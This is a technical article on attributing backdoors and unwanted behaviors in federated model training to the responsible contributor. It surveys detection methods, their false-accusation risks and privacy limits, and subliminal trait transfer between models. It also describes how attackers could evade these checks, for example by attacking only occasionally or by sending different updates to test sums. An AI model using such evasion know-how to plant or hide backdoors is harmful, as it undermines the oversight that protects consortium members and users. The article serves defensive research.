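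Honest contributors can have high scores too. Suppose a backdoor makes the model label any photo with a yellow square as a bird. An honest contributor whose photos are mostly of birds makes the model more likely to label any input as a bird, including photos with the square. The coordinator therefore computes a second score, s'_i, with the same formula and label but an unrelated input, by default random noise. The honest contributor's updates also make the model more likely to label the noise as a bird. An attacker's updates should mainly affect photos with the square, so the ratio s'_i/s_i should be low for an attacker and high for the honest contributor.

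Next, the coordinator groups contributors with similar pairs of scores. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups of points, does not need to know in advance how many there are, and leaves isolated points as outliers. The coordinator drops every cluster whose average s_i is not positive, and uses the remaining clusters to set a threshold:

threshold = (sum of s'_i over the remaining clusters) / (sum of s_i over the remaining clusters)

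It flags each remaining cluster whose own ratio is at or below the threshold.

### An example with three contributors

In this example, the model has two parameters, one saved round and a learning rate of 1. The loss gradient is (−2, 0) for the bad output and (0, −2) for the same label on an unrelated input, random noise. Raising the first parameter therefore makes the bad output more likely, and raising the second makes that label more likely for the noise. Each contributor is its own cluster. The updates keep their original lengths, which does not affect who gets flagged in this example.

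| Contributor | Update | s_i | s'_i | s'_i/s_i | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Flagged |
| B | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Not flagged |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | Dropped because s_i is negative |

For B, the first score is −(−2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6) = 0.8 and the second is −(0 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6) = 1.2. The threshold is (0 + 1.2)/(1.0 + 0.8) = 0.67, so the method flags only A. B pushed the model toward the bad output almost as strongly as A did, so a method that used only the first score would have flagged both.

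The published algorithm flags an outlier if its ratio is at or below the threshold, without first checking that s_i is positive. C's ratio of −1 is below 0.67, so if C had been an outlier, the algorithm would have flagged it as responsible for an output that its update made less likely. Anyone who uses FLForensics in a dispute should add the missing check.

### Why the method always finds a culprit

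The threshold has a more serious problem. For each remaining cluster j, let S_j be the sum of its members' first scores, S'_j the sum of their second scores, and r_j = S'_j/S_j the cluster's ratio. Since S'_j = S_j × r_j, the threshold is

(S_1 × r_1 + S_2 × r_2 + …) / (S_1 + S_2 + …)

This is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios. The weights are all positive because the coordinator has already dropped the other clusters. In the example, A's ratio of 0 has a weight of 1.0/1.8 and B's ratio of 1.5 has a weight of 0.8/1.8, which gives 0.67 again.

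The threshold is a weighted average of the remaining clusters' ratios, so it is never below the lowest ratio, and the method always flags the cluster with that ratio. If only one cluster remains, its ratio equals the threshold and it is flagged too. FLForensics therefore flags at least one cluster whenever any cluster has a positive average score. Some cluster nearly always does, because if the loss on the bad output fell during joint training, some participant's updates must have lowered it.

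Suppose all contributors are honest and form two equally large clusters with average scores of (1.0, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.0). Their ratios are 1.100 and 1.111, and the threshold is 2.1/1.9 = 1.105. The method flags everyone in the first cluster as an attacker because that cluster's ratio is about 1% lower than the second's.

In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, 20 of the 100 contributors tried to plant a backdoor with a trigger of two by two pixels. The trigger was too small to work, and the model gave the attackers' chosen label in only 0.1% of tests. FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and flagged ten honest contributors. For each class, the simulation had given ten contributors an extra share of the examples, so the method probably picked out those with the most examples of the chosen label. An all-black trigger also failed, with the same result. Jia and colleagues reasonably attribute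 the misses to the failure of the attacks, but an investigator who saw only the method's output would have accused ten honest contributors.

FLForensics therefore needs a separate test of whether there was an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest checking the ratio of every cluster with a positive score. If every ratio is between 0.2 and 5, the contributors affected the bad output and the unrelated input about equally, so the coordinator treats the output as an ordinary error and stops. This test would clear everyone in the example with ratios of 1.100 and 1.111. In the example with A, B and C, the investigation would continue because A's ratio of 0 is outside the range.

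In their trial, this test correctly identified 48 of 50 outputs caused by an attack and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. The false positive rates that Jia and colleagues report also come from runs in which at least 10% of the contributors were attackers, so they don't show how often the method would flag a contributor when nobody had attacked.

Shan and colleagues use a different test for pooled data. If unlearning either of the first two clusters changes the error, they conclude that no particular group of examples caused it. The test produced no false alarms on ordinary errors or on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a clean model. But they warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs an input so that the method attributes the error to an innocent data supplier. They want a person to confirm any finding before it has lasting consequences.

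### How accurate FLForensics is

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on five datasets. Four contain images (small color photos, clothing, handwritten digits and fruit) and one contains tweets labeled by sentiment. A fifth of the contributors were attackers, usually 20 out of 100. FLForensics classified every contributor correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset. Its worst result was on the fruit images, where it classified 95% of contributors correctly, missing one of eight attackers and accusing one of 32 honest contributors.

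| Method | Contributors classified correctly | Honest contributors flagged | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLForensics | 95–100% | 0–4% | 0–13% |
| FLForensics with only the first score | 80–100% | 0–16% | 0–50% |
| Poison Forensics, adapted | 60–100% | 0–38% | 0–50% |
| GAS, adapted | 48–99% | 1–41% | 0–100% |

GAS is an influence method for pooled data. Jia and colleagues gave it and Poison Forensics access to the contributors' private data, which FLForensics does not need, but both still usually did worse than FLForensics. With only its first score, FLForensics found nearly all the attackers but typically also flagged about one in ten honest contributors, so the second score mainly serves to reduce false accusations.

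The method also worked well when Jia and colleagues changed the conditions. When 40% of the contributors were attackers, it missed 5% of the attackers and flagged no honest contributors. When the data varied much more between contributors, it missed 15% of the attackers. With ten saved rounds, it flagged three honest contributors, compared with none with 50.

FLForensics did worse against weak attacks. When attackers had a 20% chance of sending a bad update in each round, the backdoor worked in 20% of tests and FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers. When they attacked only every tenth round, the backdoor worked in 12% of tests, and FLForensics found all the attackers but also accused ten honest contributors. Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers must choose between being effective and staying hidden. That conclusion is less reassuring for a hospital, where a model that wrongly refuses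 one question in eight is a serious problem. A coordinator should keep secret which rounds it saves, since an attacker who knew could send honest updates in those rounds.

Jia and colleagues prove that attackers have lower ratios than honest contributors with positive scores, but they assume much of what the proof is meant to establish. They define an attack as requiring that, in every saved round, a malicious update lowers the loss on the bad output at least as much as any honest update does, and lowers the loss on the unrelated input no more than any honest update does. If the loss is also roughly linear, the result follows almost immediately. The definition excludes contributors that attack only occasionally.

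An update also blends everything a contributor trained on, so a few bad examples in a large honest dataset may barely affect the contributor's score. *UTrace* (2024) instead scores individual examples and averages only each contributor's highest scores. If 10 of a hospital's 10,000 records each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average over all the records is 0.005, but the average of the top ten is 5. However, a hospital with more records is more likely to get a few high scores by chance.

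Diffuse behaviors are a bigger problem for FLForensics. It fails on untargeted attacks, which make a model worse on all kinds of inputs, because the unrelated input is then no different from the bad one. A disposition such as flattery would probably cause the same problem. If a contributor taught the model to flatter everyone, its updates would also make flattery more likely in response to an unrelated prompt. The contributor's ratio would be close to 1, like that of the honest bird collector, and the investigation might well end at the test for an attack.

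Even a correct result does not show intent, because a hospital whose records contained leftover placeholder text could have the same scores as an attacker.

### Splitting a neuron's output into shares

Gill and colleagues designed ProToken for language models. It relies on the fact that federated averaging makes every parameter of the shared model a weighted average of the contributors' parameters. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. The shared neuron's output is therefore the weighted average of what each contributor's version of the neuron would produce from the same inputs. (This holds before the activation function, a further step that is not linear.)

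Suppose a neuron receives the inputs (1, 2). Participant A has a weight of 0.75, and its version of the neuron has parameters (0.2, 0.1), so it produces 0.4. Participant B has a weight of 0.25, and its version has parameters (0.4, 0.9), so it produces 2.2. The shared neuron produces 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.85, of which 0.30 comes from A and 0.55 from B.

A neuron's output may be large but unrelated to the token the model is about to write. ProToken therefore multiplies each output by a gradient that measures how much the neuron affects the model's score for that token. For each contributor, it adds up these products over two layers in each of the last few blocks of the network, and then over all the tokens in the response. It converts the totals into probabilities and names the contributor with the highest.

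Gill and colleagues tested ProToken on four small language models, with 270 million to 1 billion parameters, in medicine, finance, mathematics and coding. Six contributors jointly trained each model for ten rounds, and two of them had data that paired the trigger phrase with a fixed refusal. ProToken identified one of those two in 98.62% of tests, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and subject. Accuracy was as low as 40% at times, and it rose quickly after the first one or two rounds, when the models had barely learned the backdoor. In an experiment with 55 contributors, 25 of them responsible, accuracy was 92.00% for one model and 95.24% for another.

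Random guessing would have been right a third of the time with six contributors and 45% of the time with 55, because naming any responsible contributor counted as correct. When Gill and colleagues used one layer at a time, including the gradient raised average accuracy from 36%, which is hardly better than guessing, to 66%.

ProToken's probabilities overstate how certain the attribution is, because the method exponentiates totals that grow with the length of the response. If hospital 3 leads another hospital by 0.5 per token, its lead after 20 tokens is 10, which makes its probability about 22,000 times as high. Gill and colleagues found that the contributors without the trigger had probabilities near zero and took this as evidence of a clear signal, but a small, consistent lead would also produce probabilities near zero.

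The score also leaves out the aggregation weights, although the split it is based on includes them. This made no difference in the main experiment, where every contributor had 2,048 examples. In a real project, a small clinic could score higher than a large hospital that had more effect on the shared model.

ProToken is also limited because it compares the contributors' models from a single round. Each contributor begins the round with the shared model, which already contains what it learned in earlier rounds. If hospital 3 planted the refusal early and then left, the remaining hospitals' models would all contain it, and ProToken would have to attribute it to one of them. This could not happen in the main experiment, because all six contributors took part in every round. FLForensics is better suited to cases where a contributor has left, because it uses saved updates from the whole run.

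### What a planted trigger proves

The ProToken experiments show that averaging does not erase the evidence of which participant taught a model a particular sentence. But a planted behavior is easier to trace than most, and Gill and colleagues ran the attribution only on responses that contained the planted sentence.

A disposition such as flattery has no fixed wording and may have no single source. Even in the migraine example, the contributors' scores hardly differed for the token "I'm", and hospital 3's score took the lead only at "sorry". Because ProToken adds up the scores of every token, it might attribute a flattering answer about migraine to the hospital with the most migraine records, even if another hospital taught the model to flatter.

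ProToken ranks the contributors, so one of them would come first even if all had encouraged flattery equally. The conversion to probabilities could then make that contributor look almost certainly responsible.

### Detecting bad updates during training

A coordinator can also examine updates as they arrive and discard suspicious ones before they affect the model. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares four aspects of each update with those of the others from the same round: the signs of its values, their rank order, the changes to the final classification layer, and the changes to the layers that extract features from the input. It flags an update if any of these is too unusual.

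Unusual data can look like an attack in such a comparison, so for backdoors FLTracer also uses a Kalman filter, a standard forecasting technique, to predict from earlier rounds how each contributor's feature layers should look. A sudden change in those layers may mean the contributor has started an attack, whereas layers that have always been odd probably come from an honest contributor with unusual data.

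In experiments where the contributors' data differed, FLTracer caught an average of 96.9% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.7% of honest ones. Three existing methods flagged 18% to 29% of honest updates in the backdoor tests. FLDetector, an older method that looks for inconsistent updates across rounds, did even worse in tests by Jia and colleagues. In one, on color photos, it flagged all 80 honest contributors and none of the 20 attackers.

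Zhang and colleagues also ran FLTracer with no attack. It flagged 8% of updates when the contributors' data differed and 4.5% when the data were similar, a higher false-alarm rate than its average with attackers present. Discarding those honest updates raised the model's accuracy slightly, from 84.4% to 84.7%. A coordinator who only wants a good model can therefore tolerate these false alarms. They are a much bigger problem if flags count as accusations, because at this rate almost every honest contributor would eventually be accused in a long training run.

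Comparing contributors with their own past can penalize an honest one whose data change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues accept this, saying they "sacrifice" such a contributor to keep poisoned data out. For example, a hospital that opened a children's ward and added its records might look like an attacker. The comparison also lacks an honest baseline for a contributor that behaves badly from the first round. When Zhang and colleagues tested this case, the backdoor worked in only 14% of tests, partly because backdoors are hard to plant while the model is still learning its main task. An attacker who knew everyone else's updates and left suspicious layers alone raised the success rate to 27%.

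*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a newer detector that computes 28 features from the contributors' updates. This detector also requires a coordinator that can see each update.

These flags are weak evidence about the cause of any particular behavior. FLTracer checks each update before anyone knows what the finished model will get wrong, so a flag means only that the update was unusual. If the coordinator discarded the flagged updates, the behavior must have come from updates that passed the check. A contributor with many flags may have got other bad updates through, but an investigator would have to score the accepted updates with a method like FLForensics to find out, which is possible only if the coordinator kept them. Zhang and colleagues found that most backdoors took about 36 rounds to plant and lasted through more than 200 rounds of later training, so the contributor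 responsible may have left long before anyone notices the behavior.

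## Can a contributor be identified when individual updates are hidden?

FLForensics and ProToken only work if the coordinator can read each contributor's update. Many federated projects prevent this because an update can reveal the private data behind it. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word, where inspecting a user's latest update can sometimes reveal words the user typed. Hospitals may also have a legal reason to hide updates, since privacy law often prohibits institutions from exposing individual gradients (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Leave-One-Out*).

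Secure aggregation protects contributors' privacy by showing the coordinator only the sum of their updates. The coordinator can then learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who. This also hides the identity of a contributor that plants a backdoor. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, built such a system for hospitals' recordings of brain activity. Some versions include safeguards against a cheating coordinator, but Rajabi and Toorani claim no protection against poisoning or backdoors.

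### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose A, B and C have updates of 5, 8 and 2 to a single parameter, already multiplied by their weights. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one member adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers are 37 for A and B, 81 for A and C, and 64 for B and C.

| Contributor | Update | Masks | Number sent |
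|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37 +81 | 23 |
| B | 8 | −37 +64 | 35 |
| C | 2 | −81 −64 | 57 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The coordinator adds 23, 35 and 57 to get 115, which wraps around to 15, the true sum. The coordinator learns nothing about A's update from the 23 alone, because every possible update would give 23 with some choice of masks, and all the choices are equally likely. Real updates have millions or billions of entries, so each pair of contributors agrees on a short secret and expands it into a full-length mask.

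If C disconnects before sending its number, C's masks stay in the sum. The contributors therefore give one another pieces of their secret keys in advance, so that enough of them together can rebuild a missing contributor's masks. But if C's upload is only late, a coordinator that has rebuilt C's masks could read it. To prevent this, each contributor also adds a private random mask to its number. The others help the coordinator recover either C's pairwise masks or its private mask, never both.

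The coordinator can still score the sum of the updates the way FLForensics scores a single update, but the score measures only how far the whole round moved the model toward a bad output, so it cannot identify the contributor responsible.

The sum of the updates also leaks a little about each contributor's data. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives upper limits on this leakage for one training method. The limits are inversely proportional to the number of participants. In experiments, leakage grew with the number of training rounds. Five hospitals that train a model together for many rounds therefore get much less protection from the sum than thousands of users training a keyboard model.

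### Asking the contributors

Hospital 3 can subtract its own update from the new shared model and measure how the model would have behaved in that round without that update. Nobody else can do this calculation, so the leave-one-out effect becomes a self-evaluation, as Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out, which makes it a poor basis for accusing a contributor.

One proposed score, called Everybody-Else, rates each contributor by averaging the reports of all the others. Each contributor reports how much better the full model performs than a model with only that contributor's update, and how much better a model with everyone else's updates performs than the starting model. Both figures measure what the others achieved. The coordinator then rescales the scores so that they add up to the full model's performance.

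The score was meant for dividing rewards, but it can be computed from a refusal rate instead of performance. Suppose that hospital 3's update alone raises the refusal rate from 0 to 0.9. Hospitals 1 and 2 each report that the other two together raised it by 0.9, and hospital 3, if honest, reports 0. Each hospital's score is the average of the other two hospitals' reports, so hospital 3 gets 0.9 and hospitals 1 and 2 each get 0.45. After the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, hospital 3 has half of the blame and each innocent hospital has a quarter.

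Hospital 3 can also lie. If it reports 0.9 as well, all three scores become 0.9 and each hospital gets a third of the blame. It cannot change the reports that make up its own score, a protection that Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove, but it can raise the other hospitals' scores until its own no longer stands out.

### Sums over overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from medical testing, where a laboratory can test many blood samples as one pool. The coordinator puts contributors into overlapping groups, receives one secure sum for each group, and tests each sum for signs of an attack.

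In one of FedGT's small examples, contributors A, B and D form one group, and B, C and E form another. If only the first group tests positive, and the tests are accurate, the attacker must be A or D, because the second group's result clears B. Testing more groups would narrow it down further. In experiments with 15 contributors and a set of small color photos, FedGT removed malicious contributors with few misses and few false alarms. It needs some groups without attackers, though. Otherwise, every test is positive and the method flags all the contributors, including the honest ones.

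Each additional group reduces privacy somewhat. If the coordinator also received the sum for A and B, it could subtract that from the sum for A, B and D to get D's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues show that, in general, a set of groups gives the same privacy as a single sum over r contributors, where r is the smallest number of contributors whose updates the coordinator can isolate by adding and subtracting group sums. The two original groups give an r of 3, but adding the extra group lowers r to 1, which leaves D with no privacy.

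### How FedAttr finds watermarked data

*FedAttr*, from May 2026, uses many more group sums to answer a narrower question. A publisher has licensed documents to some institutions and wants to know which participants in a federated project trained on them without permission. It has watermarked the documents, either by having a language model rewrite them with a slight preference for a secret list of words or by inserting invented facts, such as the designer for a nonexistent clothing brand, Velvet & Vibes. A model trained on the documents picks up the preference or repeats the facts.

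FedAttr first estimates each contributor's update from pairs of group sums. Suppose A, B, C and D have updates of 5, 8, 2 and 3, and the coordinator wants A's. It obtains two random sums that include A and two that don't:

- With A: A + B + C = 15 and A + B + D = 16, an average of 15.5.
- Without A: B + C = 10 and C + D = 5, an average of 7.5.

The difference is 8, although A's update is 5, because B and C are not evenly split between the sums with A and the sums without A. B is in both sums that include A but only one that doesn't, while C is in one sum that includes A and both that don't. The estimate therefore keeps half of B's update and subtracts half of C's. With random groups, these errors average out to zero, and using more sums makes the estimate less noisy.

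Next, the publisher adds the estimated update to the current shared model, runs its watermark detector on the result, and subtracts the detector's score for the current model alone. The subtraction matters because the shared model has already learned the watermark from earlier rounds, so adding anyone's update to it produces a model that looks watermarked. In one experiment, a test without the subtraction wrongly flagged 57% of the honest contributors, even though it used their real updates rather than estimates.

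Finally, the publisher combines the scores from T rounds:

combined score = (sum of the round scores) / √T

Dividing the sum of a contributor's scores by √T, where T is the number of rounds, keeps random noise the same size over any number of rounds, while a steady signal grows. A contributor that scores 3.3 in every round has a combined score of 3.3 after one round, 4.7 after two and 7.4 after five. FedAttr flags any contributor with a combined score above 4.

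In the main experiments, ten contributors fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model for five rounds, and three of them used data that was one-fifth watermarked documents. FedAttr identified all three and flagged none of the other seven, with both kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates. An adapted version of FLForensics, which had access to the individual updates, flagged roughly a fifth of the honest contributors. FedAttr also flagged no one in a run where no contributor used the watermarked documents, a check that most of the tracing studies lack.

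Three seeds in each of four settings give 84 judgments of honest contributors. Even if these were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3.5%. FedAttr flagged 29% of honest contributors when it used two pairs of sums per contributor instead of five. When the contributors' data differed greatly, it missed a third of the guilty ones, although running ten rounds instead of five fixed this. With even greater differences, it also flagged 11% of the honest contributors.

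In a long run, the fixed threshold of 4 could wrongly flag an honest contributor. Such a contributor might score slightly above zero in every round, perhaps because its ordinary documents share some of the watermark's preferred words. At an average of 0.3 per round, its combined score would pass 4 after 178 rounds. The error bound in *FedAttr* therefore requires a threshold greater than √T times the largest average score of an honest contributor, where T is the number of rounds. Parties that train for hundreds of rounds would have to raise the threshold as they go.

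### How much FedAttr gives back

*FedAttr* proves an upper limit on how much one estimate reveals about the contributor's true update, and the limit falls as the groups get larger. At the default settings, the estimate is still quite revealing. On average, the other contributors' updates add noise with about 0.89 times the variance of the target's own update. If all the updates are independent and equally variable, the estimate has a correlation of about 0.73 with the true update, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary sum of ten updates.

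The larger problem is that the proof covers a single estimate, but the coordinator sees all the sums. With ten contributors, it collects 100 sums per round, which gives it 100 equations with ten unknowns. Three contributors are enough to show how it could solve them. If their updates satisfy A + B = 13, A + C = 7 and B + C = 10, the three sums add up to 30 and count each update twice, so A + B + C = 15 and A = 5. By the rule of Xhemrishi and colleagues, r is almost certainly 1 for FedAttr's random groups, so the coordinator could work out every update exactly.

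*FedAttr* assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol but may be curious about private data, and the protocol doesn't forbid solving these equations. FedAttr therefore hides the updates at least partly from the publisher, but reveals to the coordinator nearly everything that secure aggregation was supposed to hide. Contributors who trust the coordinator that much could send it their updates directly. Others would have reason to object, since each would take part in about 55 sums per round instead of one. They could instead agree on a smaller set of groups and use the rule to check how much privacy is left.

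FedAttr also assumes that everyone follows the protocol, which limits what it can prove about a dishonest contributor. Someone who knew about the watermark could paraphrase the documents before training. A dishonest contributor could also send its real update to the sum that changes the model and a harmless update to the test sums, unless the protocol forced each contributor to use the same update in every sum.

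FedAttr accepts any function that scores a model, so an investigator could in principle trace a disposition such as flattery by replacing the watermark detector with a flattery grader. An honest contributor's data is unlikely to score high for the secret word list or invented brand, but flattery is common in ordinary text, so honest contributors would score well above zero on flattery. The noise from other contributors' updates would also contain flattery. *FedAttr* reports no experiment on tracing a disposition. Even with a watermark, a high score is evidence of what a contributor trained on, but not of what made the model misbehave.

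### Identifying repeat offenders with VeilFL

Some consortia may want to hide even who takes part in a round. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) describes a system that does this but still lets the consortium identify a participant that repeatedly breaks the rules.

A contributor splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the real one, and sends one part to each of two coordinators. Neither coordinator can read the update from its part alone. Together, they can check that the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is within an agreed limit without seeing the entries. For example, an update of (3, 4) has a length of 5.

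Each registered contributor has a secret number, u, and uses it to compute a different pseudonym each round. In a toy example, the pseudonym could be the remainder after dividing bᵘ by 23, where b is a public number that changes every round. If u is 4 and b is 3, the pseudonym is 12, because 81 leaves a remainder of 12. If b is 4 in the next round, the pseudonym is 3. Two submissions with the same pseudonym in one round must come from the same contributor, but nobody can link pseudonyms from different rounds without knowing u. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can work out u from a pseudonym.

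A public log records a fault if someone submits two different updates in the same round or if an update fails the length check. The log can verify a double submission from the public parts of the two updates. It cannot repeat the length check, which is private, so it relies on the signatures of both coordinators for that fault.

A committee then decrypts a tag attached to the faulty submission. The tag doesn't reveal the contributor's name, but it is the same for all of that contributor's faults, so they can be counted in the log. A separate committee may convert the tag into an entry in the membership directory only after it has appeared on a set number of faults. This delay is reasonable because an honest contributor can send an oversized update by accident.

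Mishra and colleagues prove that an honest contributor that submits at most once per round has a negligible chance of being blamed for a fault it did not cause. Every submission must include a proof that its sender knows the secret number behind the pseudonym and the tag. An attacker would need hospital 3's secret number to frame it with a duplicate, and would need both coordinators to sign a false rejection to frame it with an oversized update. The result assumes that the coordinators are honest and do not collude, and that each committee has fewer corrupt members than are needed to open a tag. It does not protect a hospital that shares its credentials.

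This is a much stronger guarantee against false accusations than any behavior-tracing method offers, but it covers only duplicate or oversized updates. Mishra and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful updates within the size limit, and a contributor with 250 backdoored documents could send an update of ordinary size.

VeilFL also makes it harder to investigate such an update later. The system never opens the tags of accepted submissions. Nobody can connect one contributor's submissions across rounds, so FedAttr's third step, which adds up a contributor's scores over several rounds, would be impossible.

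### A limit that no tracing method can beat

Secure aggregation hides which contributor changed the model, but it doesn't limit how much any contributor can change it. Differential privacy limits both how well a contributor can be identified and how much they can change the model. To protect everything a contributor sends, the parties cap the length of every update and add random noise to the sum, so that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one contributor had sent something else.

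The exact guarantee compares two training runs that differ only in what one contributor supplied. For any set of possible finished models,

probability of a model in the set in one run ≤ e^ε × probability in the other run + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an investigator who has only the finished model applies some rule to decide whether to flag hospital 3. The models that would lead to a flag form a set, so the guarantee applies to it. The true positive rate is the probability of a flag when hospital 3 supplied bad data, and the false positive rate is the probability when it supplied harmless data. Therefore

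true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With an ε of 1, a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 1%, no rule can detect more than 2.7% of guilty contributors. This limit holds regardless of computing power, even if the investigator knows everyone else's data.

The same inequality limits the harm. If the set contains every model that refuses to answer questions about migraine, the inequality compares the probability of ending up with such a model with and without hospital 3's bad data. A backdoor that would otherwise have a 1% chance of appearing can have at most a 2.7% chance. This table can therefore be read in two ways, as a limit on detection for a given false positive rate or as a limit on how likely one contributor can make a behavior:

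| ε | Limit if the rate without the bad data is 1% | Limit if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

For the larger values of ε, e^ε times the original rate exceeds 100%, so the limit comes from applying the guarantee to the opposite outcome, in which the investigator does not flag the hospital or the behavior does not appear. At an ε of 5, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so privacy at that level may not prevent tracing or harm.

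The protection is weaker for common behaviors, because the limit is a multiple of the original rate. The limit also applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, joint training raised a model's average flattery score from 0.12 to 0.31. If the other contributors' data alone would have left the average at 0.12, an ε of 1 would still allow one contributor to raise it as high as 0.33.

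A contributor's data can have a real effect across many training runs even if a single model provides only weak evidence of it. Suppose that training produces either a model that always flatters or one that never does, and that the contributor's data raise the probability of the flattering model from 12% to 31%. An investigator who flagged the contributor whenever the model flattered would have a true positive rate of 31% and a false positive rate of 12%.

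The guarantee also weakens when several contributors act together, because their values of ε add up. For an operator with ten accounts in a run with an ε of 1, the factor rises from 2.7 to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An open training project that protects each account separately therefore places almost no limit on the harm such an operator can do.

Protecting contributors with noise is hardest in small consortia, because the noise must be large enough to hide any one contributor's entire update. Among five hospitals, one update may be a fifth of the sum or more, and noise on that scale could easily ruin the model. Small consortia are also the most likely to face a dispute between known parties.

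The limit on detection applies only to people who see only what the noise protects. A coordinator that receives the individual updates and adds the noise afterward can still trace each update to its contributor. If the contributors add the noise themselves and use secure aggregation, the limit applies to the coordinator too. It doesn't apply in either case to an investigator who can inspect hospital 3's own records.

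## What if the responsible data look harmless?

Hospital 3's records could be the cause of the refusals even if an investigator read every line and found nothing wrong. A language model can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait, if another model with the trait wrote the text. A hospital that used a model to shorten or translate its notes might therefore pass on a trait that nobody can see in them.

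### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that refers to owls. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The student now tends to choose the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

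The effect extends beyond owls and numbers. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that computer code and step-by-step solutions to math problems also carried traits, even when the researchers had checked the examples by hand. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A student of a cat-loving teacher can answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" instead of just naming cats.

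Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student come from the same starting model. A model with two parameters shows why. Suppose both models start at (0, 0). A model's liking for owls equals its first parameter, and the number it writes is 2 × first + second. Training the teacher to like owls moves it to (1, 0), so it writes 2. The student is then trained only to write 2. Gradient steps change each parameter in proportion to its effect on the number, so the student ends at (0.8, 0.4). Its liking for owls has risen to 0.8, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

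A second student comes from a different starting model, in which the number is −2 × first + second. Training it to write 2 moves its parameters to (−0.8, 0.4) and reduces its liking for owls. Both students learned to write the teacher's number exactly, but only the first student's parameters affect its outputs in the same way as the teacher's.

Chauhan and Shah give an extreme example with small image networks in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. A student trained on its teacher's responses to pure random noise can learn to recognize handwritten digits if the two networks started with the same parameters. Chauhan and Shah also cite an earlier proof that this transfer must happen if training changed the teacher's parameters only slightly.

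Federated learning can easily meet the condition because every contributor starts with the same model. If hospital 3 instructs a copy of that model to be very cautious and uses it to write practice dialogues, the dialogues could make the shared model more cautious even after the hospital removes every refusal from them.

### How the trait travels

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior toward a trait when added to the model's activations. They measured how the instruction to love an animal changed the teacher's average activations, and how fine-tuning on the number lists changed the student's. The two changes pointed in similar directions. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote but kept the instruction, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Undoing the student's change along the student's own vector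 removed more than half of the new behavior.

This account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues added vectors for 16 animals, one at a time, to an untrained copy of the model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model choose those animals, and students did not learn to prefer them from number lists either. An investigator who suspects a particular teacher could run the same check before retraining any model. The check isn't perfect. The peacock vector worked well, but the student needed ten passes over the data, instead of two, to learn the preference.

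Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students imitate a steering vector if researchers used one to create the teacher, but not if the teacher got its trait from an instruction. Blank and colleagues mainly studied teachers given an instruction. They also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters. It is not yet known how much of this applies to a large joint run that trains every parameter.

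*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (ICLR 2026) traces the signal in the data to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different biases would have written different tokens. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the transfer of the bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for a consortium whose members use different models.

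An investigator is more likely to detect the signal in gradients than in activations. *Non-Semantic Distillation* compared number lists from teachers with and without a bias toward an animal. The model's activations showed no sign of the animal, but its gradients correlated with the vector that had steered the biased teacher. Activations mostly reflect what a text is about, which is numbers in both cases, while gradients reflect how the text differs from what the model would have written.

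Suppose the model writes 713 at a certain position 10% of the time, and the biased teacher writes it 12% of the time. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for 713 is the probability the model gave 713, minus 1 if 713 came next. Averaged over the teacher's lists, this is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. The standard error of that average is about 0.03 with 100 lists, which is too large to distinguish the difference from chance, but about 0.005 with 4,000 lists, which is small enough.

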